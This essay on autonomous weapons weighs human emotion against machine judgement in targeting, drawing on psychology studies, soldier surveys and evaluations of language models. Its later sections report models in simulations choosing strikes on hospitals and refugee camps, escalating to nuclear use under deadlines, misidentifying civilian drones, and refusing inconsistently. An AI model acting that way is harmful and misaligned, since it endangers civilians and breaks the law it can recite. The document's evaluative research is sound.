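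The rule is meant to keep chemicals out of battle altogether, and it does not rank weapons by how much they hurt. A robot that shot enemy soldiers with rifle bullets might therefore be lawful when one that sprayed them with tear gas was not, which can look perverse. Governments have also banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, although such lasers need not kill anyone. Canning's heat beam and loudspeaker are not chemicals, so the Convention does not ban them, but they must still pass the other parts of the review.

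A non-lethal munition does not remove the duty to spare civilians either. The law of war defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which does not mention death. If a robot mistook farmers for raiders, firing rubber bullets at them would fit that definition much more clearly than playing them a loud warning would.

So the legality of using tear gas can change within a day. If hungry villagers riot at the depot gate, soldiers who restore order there may be enforcing the law, and tear gas may be allowed. If enemy fighters then use the crowd as cover for an assault, firing the gas at them becomes hard to distinguish from a method of warfare. A robot carrying tear gas would have to judge the whole situation, not just identify weapons, to recognise when the riot had turned into a battle.

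## Experiments and soldier surveys on human judgement about force

Critics of autonomous weapons assume that emotion and practical wisdom make people better at choosing targets, while Heller thinks that soldiers' emotions often make their judgement worse. Researchers have tested parts of both claims on patients with brain injuries, angry students, police officers and soldiers at war. None of the main studies compares a person with a machine choosing real targets. Most measure how fast people respond or how often they make mistakes, because these are much easier to score than wisdom.

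### Patients with blunted emotions

Some real patients resemble the imaginary corporal who lost his feelings in a head injury. They have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that helps process emotion.

Psychologists often give these patients moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a large man into the path of a runaway trolley to save several people. In 2007 Koenigs and colleagues found that patients with this damage were more willing than other people to choose such harm for the sake of a greater number. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, a review of this research, cites two other teams that found the same. According to another review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, the patients usually give normal answers to milder dilemmas, such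 as whether to cheat on taxes. They differ when they would have to cause serious injury themselves, deciding faster than other people and showing less of the slight sweating that accompanies emotion.

Studies of other people fit this pattern. Healthy people whose skin reacts strongly to a dilemma are less likely to endorse the harm. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, showed more emotional arousal than the comparison group and less often approved of sacrificing one person.

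So emotion probably affects these judgements, but critics also need to show that it improves them. Philosophers disagree about whether pushing the man is wrong. But the law of war forbids soldiers to kill a civilian deliberately, even to save others. A soldier who judged as these patients do might therefore be too ready to break one of its most important rules.

The patients also tend to judge an act by its outcome and neglect what the person intended. Suppose one guard tries to murder a villager and misses, while another kills a villager because his rifle goes off by accident. Most people would condemn the first guard more severely, but these patients might not. This less famous finding may support the critics more strongly, because intentions matter a great deal in targeting, especially when fighters wear no uniform. However, the experimenters told the patients what each person intended,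 whereas a sentry has to work that out.

*The role of social cognition in decision making* describes how patients with the same injury played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. The patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, apparently because they reacted to them more strongly. A lack of emotion alone cannot explain both this result and their answers about pushing a man in front of a trolley. The game involved real money, but the trolley dilemma was hypothetical, so the patients' answers to it may not predict what they would do.

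The experiments on these patients are evidence about how people make moral judgements, and the findings may not extend to machines. A brain that normally relies on emotion may judge badly after losing it, but a machine that never had emotion might make moral judgements in another way, or not at all.

### Psychopathy and different kinds of feeling

People with psychopathic traits offer another test, since they tend to lack empathy and guilt without having had a brain injury. Hauser, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, report that earlier research found a small and inconsistent link between these traits and willingness to sacrifice one person for several. They gave similar dilemmas to 60 criminal offenders to see whether differences in the ability to take another person's perspective might explain the inconsistency.

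People who agree to kill to save others in an ordinary moral dilemma may care a great deal about those they would save, or they may care little about the rule against killing, and their answer alone doesn't show which. Researchers have therefore developed the CNI model, which separates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for doing nothing. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of work with this model, finds that people with more psychopathic traits are consistently less sensitive to moral norms. Some studies also find them less sensitive to consequences, but others do not. None of these findings suggests that they agree to kill out of greater concern for the people it would save.

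*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* describes an experiment in which 102 students said whether an act was acceptable and, separately, whether they would do it. Students with stronger psychopathic traits, especially a lack of feeling, were more likely to say they would sacrifice someone, but no more likely to call it acceptable. If this holds outside the laboratory, losing emotion could change how the corporal behaves even though he still believes that civilians have a right to their lives. His officers would therefore have good reason to check his conduct rather than assume it had stayed the same.

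The result is only a correlation among students answering a questionnaire, and a machine has no moral beliefs that it could act against. Still, the result somewhat supports the idea that feeling helps people act on their beliefs.

The kind of feeling also matters. *Turning off the empathy switch* separates concern for another person from distress at one's own discomfort. People who felt less concern or more distress chose the sacrifice more often. A soldier overwhelmed by distress might therefore make the same choice as one who felt little concern for the victim. This is close to Aristotle's view that a wise person needs the right feelings, and it counts against any claim that more emotion improves judgement.

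Many of these studies draw on a popular theory that emotion makes people refuse the sacrifice while careful thought makes them accept it. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 results from experiments with 14,003 participants in which researchers tried to change how much people deliberated, for instance by rushing them or giving them a second task. On average, this had no statistically significant effect on their answers. The analysis did not test whether emotion makes people refuse, but it is a reason not to assume that refusal is just an emotional reaction or that acceptance comes from more careful thought.

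### Anger and imaginary guns

A guard has to recognise a weapon before he can make a moral judgement about the person holding it. In 2010, Jolie Baumann and David DeSteno, psychologists at Northeastern University, tested whether emotion interferes with that recognition. As Baumann explained in the university's *3Qs*, participants wrote essays meant to make them feel angry, happy, sad or disgusted, and then looked for threats in photographs. Angry participants mistook everyday objects such as wallets and cameras for guns more often than they overlooked guns. This bias was stronger in them than in people who felt disgusted, happy, sad or neutral, so a bad mood alone does not explain it.

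Emotion can lead to false alarms by making people readier to call anything a gun, or by making them worse at telling guns from other objects. The table shows the difference with invented figures for three viewers, who each see 100 armed and 100 unarmed people.

| | Calm viewer | Viewer who is readier to see guns | Viewer who is worse at telling objects apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed people correctly seen as armed | 90 | 96 | 80 |
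| Unarmed people wrongly seen as armed | 10 | 20 | 20 |

The second and third viewers raise the same number of false alarms, but the second misses fewer guns. An officer might accept those false alarms if missing a gun was especially dangerous, and might lower a robot's threshold for firing for the same reason. But an essay about something annoying does not make guns more common or more dangerous, so these participants had no good reason to change their standard.

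Anger after a real attack may make people both worse at distinguishing threats from harmless objects and more inclined to see everything as a threat. Wormwood et al. (2016), in *Understanding emotion in context*, ran three studies with Northeastern students after the Boston Marathon bombing, starting within 24 hours. In the week of the bombing, angry students showed both effects relative to a comparison group, but the results were different one month and five months later. Soldiers who have just lost a friend are probably more like students in that week than students on an ordinary day, though no laboratory can safely reproduce what those soldiers go through.

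Bill Lewinski, director of the Force Science Institute, praised the original study in Police1, a news site for police officers, but warned against applying it too broadly to real police shootings. His caution seems right, because the participants were looking at photographs and nobody would die if they got one wrong.

These results support Arkin's view that anger makes people dangerous, and they weaken the argument that a human guard sees a situation more accurately because he has feelings. They don't show that a machine would do better, since the robot at the depot, which cannot feel anger, still mistook a walking stick for a rifle.

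### Fear and the decision to shoot

Police officers are closer to the guard at the depot than students are, because they are armed and trained. In 2012 Nieuwenhuys and colleagues reported that officers were more inclined to shoot when they were anxious. *Factors Influencing Marksmanship in Police Officers*, a review, includes a study of 237 recruits aged 19 or 20, in which those who felt more anxious tended to shoot less well. Anxiety may not be the cause, since recruits who know they shoot badly have a reason to be anxious.

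A frightened officer may also be right to feel that he has no time. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, which tests a training method for police cadets, cites an experiment in which suspects took an average of 360 milliseconds to raise a gun that was pointing at the ground and fire it. Officers who were already aiming at them took 380 milliseconds to fire back. An officer who waits to be sure may therefore be shot first, even under nearly perfect conditions. Yet the paper also reports that Norwegian officers in real confrontations tended to hold their fire until a threat became an attack.

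The 20-millisecond gap supports Arkin's proposal that a robot should wait for the other side to fire first, though waiting would be less useful if the suspect was aiming at a villager.

Training can improve how people look at a threat. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* reviews 15 studies that tracked officers' eyes. In one, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect looked at the object in his hand 18 per cent of the time at first and 71 per cent later. Knowing where to look is closer to a technical skill than to the experienced eye that Aristotle admired, because it would help a murderer to see a gun just as much as it helps an officer.

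Nine of the 15 studies let participants choose only between shooting and holding fire, and scored each choice by whether the suspect was armed. By that standard, shooting someone who is about to surrender a gun counts as correct. These tests cannot record what the wise guard at the depot did instead of shooting. Participants also had no non-lethal weapon, so the experiments cannot show whether anger or fear would make people use one too readily.

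### What soldiers in Iraq reported

The US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006. It was the team's fourth survey and the first to ask about ethics. Arkin cites it as evidence that robots could behave better than soldiers.

According to the Sun Journal, only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines surveyed agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. More than 40 per cent in each group would allow torture to save a comrade's life. Fewer than half said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent person.

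*Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), an Army press release, reported that about 10 per cent of troops admitted mistreating noncombatants, which meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. The true figure may be higher. A later article by Army doctors gives the soldiers' answers separately, and 13 per cent of them admitted to the property damage alone. Yet one official said in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* that troops with hostile thoughts had not acted on them, which is hard to reconcile with what the troops reported.

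Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating someone as those with low levels. The pattern was similar for soldiers who had been in heavy combat and for those with signs of a mental health problem. This fits Arkin's account of enraged soldiers, but the survey does not show that anger caused the mistreatment. Soldiers who had been in heavy combat had more to be angry about and probably met more civilians in dangerous places.

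The association is also weaker than it may sound. If about 10 per cent of all soldiers reported mistreating someone, and the angry ones were at most twice as likely to do so, then at least about 80 per cent of the angry soldiers reported no mistreatment. Some of them may have lied, but others presumably restrained themselves, and the survey had no question about what held them back. Knowing whether it was pity, discipline or fear of punishment would be useful, because the critics' argument relies on pity and Arkin's machines could do without it.

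The survey covered kicks, curses and broken property, not whom soldiers had chosen to shoot, so it is poor evidence about target selection. It does provide quite good evidence that people misuse milder force. An army that issued non-lethal weapons would be giving them to some soldiers who already hurt civilians for no good reason.

### Training soldiers in battlefield ethics

A second survey in 2007 found similar levels of misconduct, so a general in Iraq ordered a training programme. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, assessed it in a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. The method was simple:

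1. Senior officers taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, until the training reached everyone.
2. Small groups who served together watched short clips from war films. In a scene from *Platoon*, soldiers attack villagers in a rage. In one from *Black Hawk Down*, a soldier has to decide whether a child is an enemy.
3. Their leader followed a script of questions and linked each scene to problems that the unit was facing.
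4. The whole session took 60 to 90 minutes.

The researchers compared 397 soldiers who answered the 2007 survey before the training with 421 from the same brigade who answered about three months after it. Both groups were random samples and described roughly three months of their deployment.

| What soldiers reported | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Met ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
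| Insulted or cursed noncombatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a noncombatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a noncombatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the fall in hitting and kicking, which could easily be due to chance. The training may also have changed what soldiers were willing to admit. Their commanders had just told them which behaviour was unacceptable, so some may have given the answers they thought their commanders wanted, even though the survey was anonymous. The fall in reports of mistreatment by others is a little more reassuring, because soldiers had less reason to hide it, though some may have kept quiet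 out of loyalty to their unit.

The study had no untrained comparison group, so something else might have improved behaviour over those months. Warner and colleagues reply that soldiers generally behaved worse the longer they stayed in Iraq. The second group had also seen more of several kinds of combat. Both points make the improvement more impressive, but they cannot replace a control group.

Combat exposure was the strongest predictor of mistreatment. The researchers scored each soldier's exposure from 0 to 45, and each extra point raised the odds of mistreating someone by about 7 per cent, so ten extra points would nearly double them. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside their base scored 19.1 on average, and the rest scored 8.2. Post-traumatic stress disorder made no difference once the researchers allowed for combat and other factors, although it had seemed to quadruple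 the odds before that adjustment. These estimates are fragile because only 28 soldiers in this analysis had mistreated anyone.

The analysis did not include anger, so it cannot show whether anger, like post-traumatic stress, would have stopped mattering once the researchers controlled for combat, or whether anger is how combat leads to mistreatment. The difference matters for Arkin's argument. If anger is the link, removing it should help. If heavy fighting leads to mistreatment in some other way, perhaps because units in danger come to see every local as an enemy, their commanders might pass that attitude on to a robot through its settings.

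The training results give the critics some support. The training used particular cases and the example of experienced leaders, much as Aristotle recommended, and the share of soldiers who did not know what to do fell by almost two-thirds. But 90 minutes is too short a time to acquire practical wisdom. The soldiers may simply have learned what their leaders expected, and an engineer could program those expectations into a machine.

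Arkin's comparison between robots and soldiers is also harder to make if an hour or so of discussion can cut some kinds of misconduct by more than half. The fair comparison is then with soldiers whose army has trained them as well as it reasonably can, rather than with the soldiers in the 2006 survey.

### People who check a machine's advice

Critics usually want a human to approve each target. That helps only if the human can recognise when the machine is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The experiment worked as follows:

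1. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with no time limit.
2. They then identified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden.
3. After most answers they received advice. The experimenters randomly varied whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had finished testing and training, and whether the advice was correct.
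4. Participants could keep their answer or change it.

They changed it 23 per cent of the time. For advice from an AI, the rate depended on people's knowledge and experience of AI. After allowing for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimated a rate of 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The fall among people with the most background is less certain than the rise before it, because few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both factual questions about it correctly.

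In practice, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would give 2.5. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to take advice, so changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who takes advice from machines than about who trusts them too much.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 West Point cadets, who are training to be US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to find the right answer themselves. When an AI gave wrong advice in these rounds, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for a cadet and 18.2 per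 cent for a member of the public.

The cadets also paid more attention to whether their adviser had finished testing. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when it had and 4.6 per cent when it had not, while the young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right compared with 52 per cent for the public, but the gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers allowed for this.

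Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and the two groups took it three years apart. Between the two surveys, many people learned to use chatbots and may have come to distrust them.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer, which should have left about half of the trials with AI advice. But 702 people doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 1,560 such trials in all, and the analysis includes 1,592. If it also includes trials in which the AI agreed with the participant,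 many people counted as rejecting good advice had been right from the start. The result about wrong advice does not have this problem, because anyone who switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one clearly followed it.

Even the cadets' good result may not carry over to war. They had to decide for themselves before they saw the machine's advice, whereas an officer who approves targets from a list sees the machine's proposal first. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the best protection against automation bias is to make people check a machine's answer independently, and the experiment built this in. The cadets were also in no danger, and they only had to match shapes, not work out why three people were walking towards a fence. Shooting down a friendly aircraft counted the same as letting an enemy one pass.

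The experiment also could not measure what happens when a machine fails to raise an alarm and the person watching it does nothing. An operator supervising a sentry robot is likely to face that problem often, because the robot may classify a villager as hostile without marking the case as uncertain.

Better software could make human checking worse. A review that Kahn and colleagues discuss found that people made more errors of automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has approved 500 correct targets in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. If that target is wrong, his pity and practical wisdom will not help the person on the screen unless something prompts him to check.

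## Tests of what machines can judge

The critics' second premise is that machines have neither emotion nor practical wisdom. How far anyone can test this depends on what a sentry needs. A sentry has to recognise objects, such as a rifle or a white flag, then judge what they mean in the situation and what to do about them. A good human sentry also cares what happens to the people involved.

Researchers can score a machine's recognition and judgement by comparing its answers with the right ones, or with what experts would accept. This method can't measure whether the machine cares, because a robot that held fire at the depot out of concern for the villagers would get the same mark as one that held fire because its programmers had rewarded it for doing so. Tests can therefore show how well machines judge, but not whether they ever act for the right reasons.

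### Recognising objects

Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that much of the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians consists of recognising objects. In a war between regular armies, a weapon may only have to tell a tank from a tractor, or a uniform from ordinary clothes. The law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, so an attacker has to recognise raised hands or a white flag but does not have to infer unexpressed intentions. Against fighters without uniforms, Wood thinks a machine could often hold fire until somebody used a weapon. He accepts that it would then miss some lawful targets, such as a lookout or a man directing mortar fire by phone.

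If he is right, the law requires less practical wisdom than the critics suppose. But machines can still misidentify objects when a harmless one looks like a dangerous one. Acharya, Goyette and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion*, tested this in a simulation where a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, directed four robots defending an area. Three models that can also interpret images (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash) played 80 games each. The models received a still picture of each approaching object, which had a 70 per cent chance of being a hostile drone, a 15 per cent chance of being a bird and a 15 per cent chance of being a civilian drone.

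In all 240 games, the models sent a robot after a bird at most once. They sent robots after civilian drones far more often, including 134 times by Gemini. The pictures had no blur, distance or bad light, so the task would probably be harder with a real camera. Larger models might do better, since these three are among the smaller ones their makers sell.

The defenders could also choose between milder and harsher force. Two robots could surround an intruder and capture it, or one could ram it and be lost. In a version without pictures, Llama 3.3 70B mostly rammed, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and a DeepSeek model tended to capture. The captures probably didn't reflect mercy, because the instructions awarded more points for them and the intruders were only robots.

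Wood describes a hypothetical case similar to the depot. A small armed drone enters an enemy headquarters, where it recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The commander expects the drone to kill three to five civilians, whereas a bomb would kill all the civilians inside, usually five to ten. Wood concludes that the law would forbid the commander from using the bomb. That seems right if those are the only options, but it does not address the cleaner's complaint that the machine targeted her because of her mop.

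A robot sentry also has to hold fire when its identification is uncertain. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) tested five models on images of battlefield first aid, including questions where the right response was to decline to answer. Qwen2-VL-7B had the best recognition score, 85 per cent, but correctly declined only 26 per cent of those questions. InternVL3-38B scored 74 per cent on recognition and 93 per cent on declining. The test used medical images rather than targets, but it suggests that an army choosing a model by recognition score alone could get one that rarely holds back when it should.

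### Knowing the rules and keeping to them

Language models answer questions about the law of war quite well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested about 20 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American manuals on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The questions were written with the help of language models and human checkers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did best, with an average of 95.4 per cent across the categories. The weakest, Mistral 7B, scored 81.1 per cent; guessing among the three options would give about 33. Even the stronger models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners.

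One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer restates the rules of proportionality and precautions. An officer would have to decide whether 15 deaths would be excessive, but the question does not test that judgment. A model could therefore answer correctly without being able to apply the rules to a particular case. Aristotle illustrates this gap with a person who knows that light meat is easy to digest but does not know which meats are light.

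Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested what models do when they have to choose targets themselves:

1. One model played all six countries in an aerial conflict lasting 14 turns.
2. On each turn, each country chose three actions from a list of 30, which ran from diplomacy to air strikes.
3. Fifteen of the actions were strikes. Five hit military targets, five hit "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as bridges and power stations, and five hit civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.
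4. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each went through 30 runs, ten in each of three regions.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | 66.7% | About 33% | 16.7% |
| Average strikes on civilian targets per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Average strikes on dual-use targets per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The list labelled the targets plainly, so a model that bombed the civilian hospital had not mistaken it for a barracks. GPT-4o shared first place on the test by Johns and colleagues, yet it attacked civilian targets in about a third of its runs in this one. The two tests are too different for an exact comparison, but they suggest that a model, like a person, can state a rule correctly and still break it while pursuing a goal.

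The results look less alarming when compared with random choice. In each run, six countries choose three actions on each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 choices, and a player who picked at random would hit civilian targets about 42 times. Even LLaMA-3.1 did so fewer than four times on average. The models therefore had a strong tendency to avoid these targets, but they were not reliable enough to be trusted to control a bomber. Drinkall acknowledges that making half the available actions strikes may have encouraged aggression. He also had no human players, so the experiment cannot show whether officers would have done better.

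The models' choices also became more harmful as the crisis went on. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty figure based on three past attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average figure per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The figures are rough because they come from so few attacks, but the increase is a reason to test a machine over a long period before leaving it unsupervised for that long.

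### Legal judgement when the facts are unclear

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested decisions closer to those that officers face. They asked nine models what to do in 136 written scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The scenarios included human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists, which three language models used to mark the answers.

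Claude Opus 4.6 did best, complying with the law at 92.0 per cent of the points where a legal constraint applied. GPT-5.4 Pro complied at 88.5 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, complied at 31.0 per cent, and at only 7.5 per cent after being compressed to save memory. Small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them. These failures are worrying for unsupervised weapons, because a drone that has lost its radio link can use only the software it carries.

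The best model, at 92 per cent, still broke the law about once in every twelve opportunities. An army would not keep an officer it knew had that record. But Li and colleagues tested only models, and nobody knows how officers would score on the same checklists.

The models that mentioned the relevant legal constraints more often also obeyed them more often. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to notice a constraint, which fits the critics' view that wisdom depends on sensitivity to what matters. Better models may simply do better at everything, but another result supports the conclusion. When five of the models reasoned step by step before answering, their compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points, apparently because they wrote out checks such as whether the target was a protected site. These checks therefore made up for only a little of the sensitivity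 that critics attribute to wisdom.

The models performed badly when reports contradicted each other. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 for the tactical quality of its decisions when it had complete information. Its score fell to 0.74 when the researchers removed 40 per cent of the information, and to 0.48 when they replaced the same share with conflicting reports. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the other, whereas a sensible guard would send somebody to look. The tactical score covers choosing priority targets, allocating forces, timing and protecting one's own troops, but not sparing civilians. The fall is therefore evidence of poor judgement under uncertainty, but it does not show how many more civilians would have died.

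The marking is questionable because the three models that marked the answers were among the nine tested, so each helped to grade itself. Li and colleagues compared the marking with human experts' judgements on 27 scenarios and found a strong correlation. That makes the large gap between the best and smallest models believable, but differences of a few points among the leading models could easily come from the marking.

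How often a model refused to answer was a poor guide to its legal judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 per cent, yet Claude complied with the law more often. The leading commercial models refused scenarios from the Arab–Israeli conflict, but none of the nine models refused any from the former Soviet Union, where the violence was just as bad. This inconsistency suggests that the refusals did not reflect practical wisdom.

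### Wargames

Wargames test judgement over a series of decisions against an opponent who responds. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games over 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

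No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. Deadlines made a large difference. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75 per cent with one. Payne describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat.

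Wise leaders also act differently when time is short, so a model that changes its behaviour under a deadline is not necessarily showing bad judgement. But an army could test a model in slow crises, find it restrained, and then discover that it is less restrained in a fast one. Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues put language models and national security experts through the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models, which are now old, were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario.

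*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that framing also affected whether models would take part at all. Several models refused when the researchers asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. People who would never harm anyone launch missiles in board games because they know that nobody will die. A model's choices in a wargame, whether aggressive or restrained, may likewise be a poor guide to what it would do with a real weapon.

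### Moral verdicts on written cases

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. Participants also preferred moral explanations from GPT models to those written by a representative sample of Americans.

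These ratings measure what readers find convincing, and good prose probably raises them. They are still evidence that a machine's moral views need not sound crude or mechanical, but they are much weaker evidence that a machine would judge well at a checkpoint.

Whoever writes a test case has already done much of the judging. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests whether models judge the same act differently when the countries involved are swapped. In one scenario, Saudi forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill one suspected militant, and 106 Yemeni civilians die. A model called this a severe violation of the law of war. It reached the same verdict when Yemen was the attacker, though it began that answer by questioning the premise. But the scenario states that military experts thought precision weapons or ground troops could have achieved the same aim with few civilian casualties.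 A real commander would have had to work that out before the attack, perhaps without expert advice.

The same thing would happen if somebody wrote up the depot incident. The description "A limping villager, deafened by shelling, walks up a lit road leaning on a stick" makes it almost obvious that the right choice is to hold fire, and most models would probably say so. The robot's cameras had recorded all of this except the deafness, but its software didn't identify the limp as important. A fairer test would give the model hours of mostly uneventful raw video without telling it when to pay attention.

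A model may also have read about a case, or one very like it, during training. Li and colleagues tried to remove scenarios that models had memorised, but they could use their more rigorous check only on open models, because it required access to the models' internal probabilities. An enemy at a real fence would try to look like something the machine had learned to ignore. And GPT-4o could recite the rules and still bomb civilian targets in a game, so a model that judges a case correctly may still act wrongly.

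### Emotion-like representations

Researchers can look inside a language model for something that works like emotion, though they cannot measure whether a machine cares. As the model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers internally. Researchers look for a pattern in these numbers that is associated with fear, for example. They then strengthen that pattern, a technique called *steering*, to see whether the model's output changes.

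According to *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), Anthropic found 171 emotion concepts in its model Claude. These concepts became active in fitting situations, and steering them changed the model's behaviour. The concepts active inside the model could differ from what it expressed. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that such patterns are consistent across languages and sets of text, and that steering works especially well for basic emotions such as sadness, anger and fear.

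The claim that machines contain nothing like emotion is therefore too simple. If an internal pattern linked to distress made an automated sentry reassess an injured man, it would serve some of the same function as pity in a human guard. Experiments in which a passage is rewritten to sound sadder do not show that this would happen. Testing it would require images of people approaching a fence.

These findings also do not settle whether the model feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear because a character in a story is afraid, or because the user is. Human writing is also full of connections between fear, anger, joy and shame. A program trained to predict that writing would learn those connections even if it felt nothing, and they would affect its output because they help it choose the next word. Better evidence would be an internal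 state that tracked what was happening to the system itself and that human writing could not fully explain.

Even that would leave room for doubt, since a thermostat's state also depends on what happens to it, and few people think it feels cold. But we cannot observe other people's feelings directly either, so we infer them from their behaviour and from their having bodies and brains like ours. A language model behaves like us in some ways but lacks our biology, which makes feeling harder to infer but does not rule it out. The second premise's claim about emotion is therefore plausible but unproven.

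A pattern that worked like pity would also share a weakness of Arkin's governor. Engineers who could strengthen the pattern could presumably weaken it if a government ordered them to.

### The software in most weapons

Most fielded weapons do not run on language models. Wood notes that the vast majority of autonomous weapons in use or development attack equipment such as tanks, aircraft and missiles. Many home in on a radio signal, a radar signature, or a particular speed and heading. A radar-homing missile cannot answer questions about proportionality and does not need to.

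Language models' scores on legal tests therefore do not show how often these weapons hit the wrong things, or whether the weapons are improving. An army needs to know how often a particular weapon's sensors and software will pick the wrong object in the place where it will be used. Wood observes, for example, that some anti-tank weapons may mistake farm machinery for armoured vehicles, and testing them around tractors would show how often this happens, if at all.

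The language-model results are more relevant to software that advises commanders. Drinkall lists several American programmes of this kind, including Thunderforge, which uses language models to help draft military plans under human oversight. A model's bad judgement would do harm there only if a person accepted it, so the risk depends on both how often the model errs and how carefully people check its output. If armies let language models direct armed robots, as Acharya and colleagues did in their simulation, the results would apply more directly to the weapons. Even then, a model that did well on written scenarios could fail when it had to rely on images from a muddy camera.

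## What non-lethal weapons and autonomous systems have done in use

Police and armies have fired non-lethal weapons at crowds for more than fifty years, and some air defences have been able to fire by themselves for nearly as long. Almost none of this real-world record concerns a weapon that is both non-lethal and unsupervised, so a forecast about the robot at the depot has to combine evidence on the munitions with evidence on the machines.

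### Rubber and plastic bullets

*Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 26 studies of people hit by rubber and plastic bullets, beanbag rounds and shot pellets. Of the 1,984 injured people in those studies, 53 died and 300 were permanently disabled. Among the survivors, 71 per cent of injuries were severe, meaning they needed professional medical care.

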